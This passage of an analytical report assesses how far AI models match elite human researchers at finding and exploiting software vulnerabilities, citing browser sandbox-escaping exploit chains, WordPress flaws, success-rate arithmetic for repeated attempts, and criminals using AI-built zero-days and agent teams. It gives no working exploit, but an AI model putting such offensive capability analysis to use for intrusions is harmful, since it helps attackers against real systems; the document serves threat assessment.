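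The user's skill still affects what gets attacked. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites. Kues, a professional researcher, spent $25 on GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in WordPress itself that let an attacker run code (*Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, 2026). Brokers pay $500,000 for that kind of flaw. These are single successes, and we don't know how many similar searches found nothing. No controlled trial seems to have measured how much the agents of late 2026 help elite researchers, but XBOW's six days suggest the benefit could be far larger than the 2025 trials found.

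### Whether the targets were real ones

The fourth premise was weakest in early 2026, when most exploit tests left out the browser's outer sandbox. The Chrome chain escaped that sandbox, and Google judged the result by the rules it applies to human researchers. XBOW's demonstration ran in Chrome Beta, which Google releases shortly before the stable version, so some of the code may have had less scrutiny. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had built five exploit chains in laboratory tests, covering Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux.

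Models hadn't broken some targets, including FrontierCyber's elite tier, which is a good reason not to extend the claim to every hardened product. The claim could still hold for browsers and kernels, since very few human researchers can break all of these targets either. Most elite researchers specialise, so a fair comparison would test the model against a browser researcher on browsers.

### When volume can replace skill

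A model that rarely succeeds may still be as useful as an expert if it can make many attempts at low cost. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. A thousand attempts then have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000), and 357 attempts match a single try by an expert who succeeds 30% of the time.

However, the attempts may not be independent. If the 0.1% means that the model can always break one target in a thousand and never the others, repeating the attack on one target leaves the chance of success at 0.1%. In an intermediate case, the model has a 1% chance per attempt on a tenth of targets and none on the rest. Its average is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen target succeed only about 10% of the time.

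Tang and colleagues saw this on a small scale. Some weak players kept asking for a full solution in the same chat, so the earlier failures stayed in the model's context. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks in general. Players probably did it more on hard challenges, which would explain part of the difference, but the repeated attempts were certainly not independent.

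Alarms are even worse for this strategy. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the model gets only one attempt and its chance of success is 0.1% again, while the expert's is still 30%. Even if only one failure in a hundred raises the alarm, the model's chance of succeeding before that happens is about 9%.

In OpenAI's Linux run, the agents turned 55% of the flaws they reproduced into full exploits, at about $1,280 per exploit. They had the advantage of working on private copies, where failures set off no alarm, and they made many attempts. But writing a full exploit is difficult, so a success rate that high shouldn't be put down to luck.

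Volume also suits criminals who will take any victim. In May 2026 Google disrupted a plan to use a zero-day exploit, probably written with AI, against many targets at once. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that criminals have to keep changing targets to extort money, so they do best by using a zero-day quickly. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by November attackers were using teams of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.
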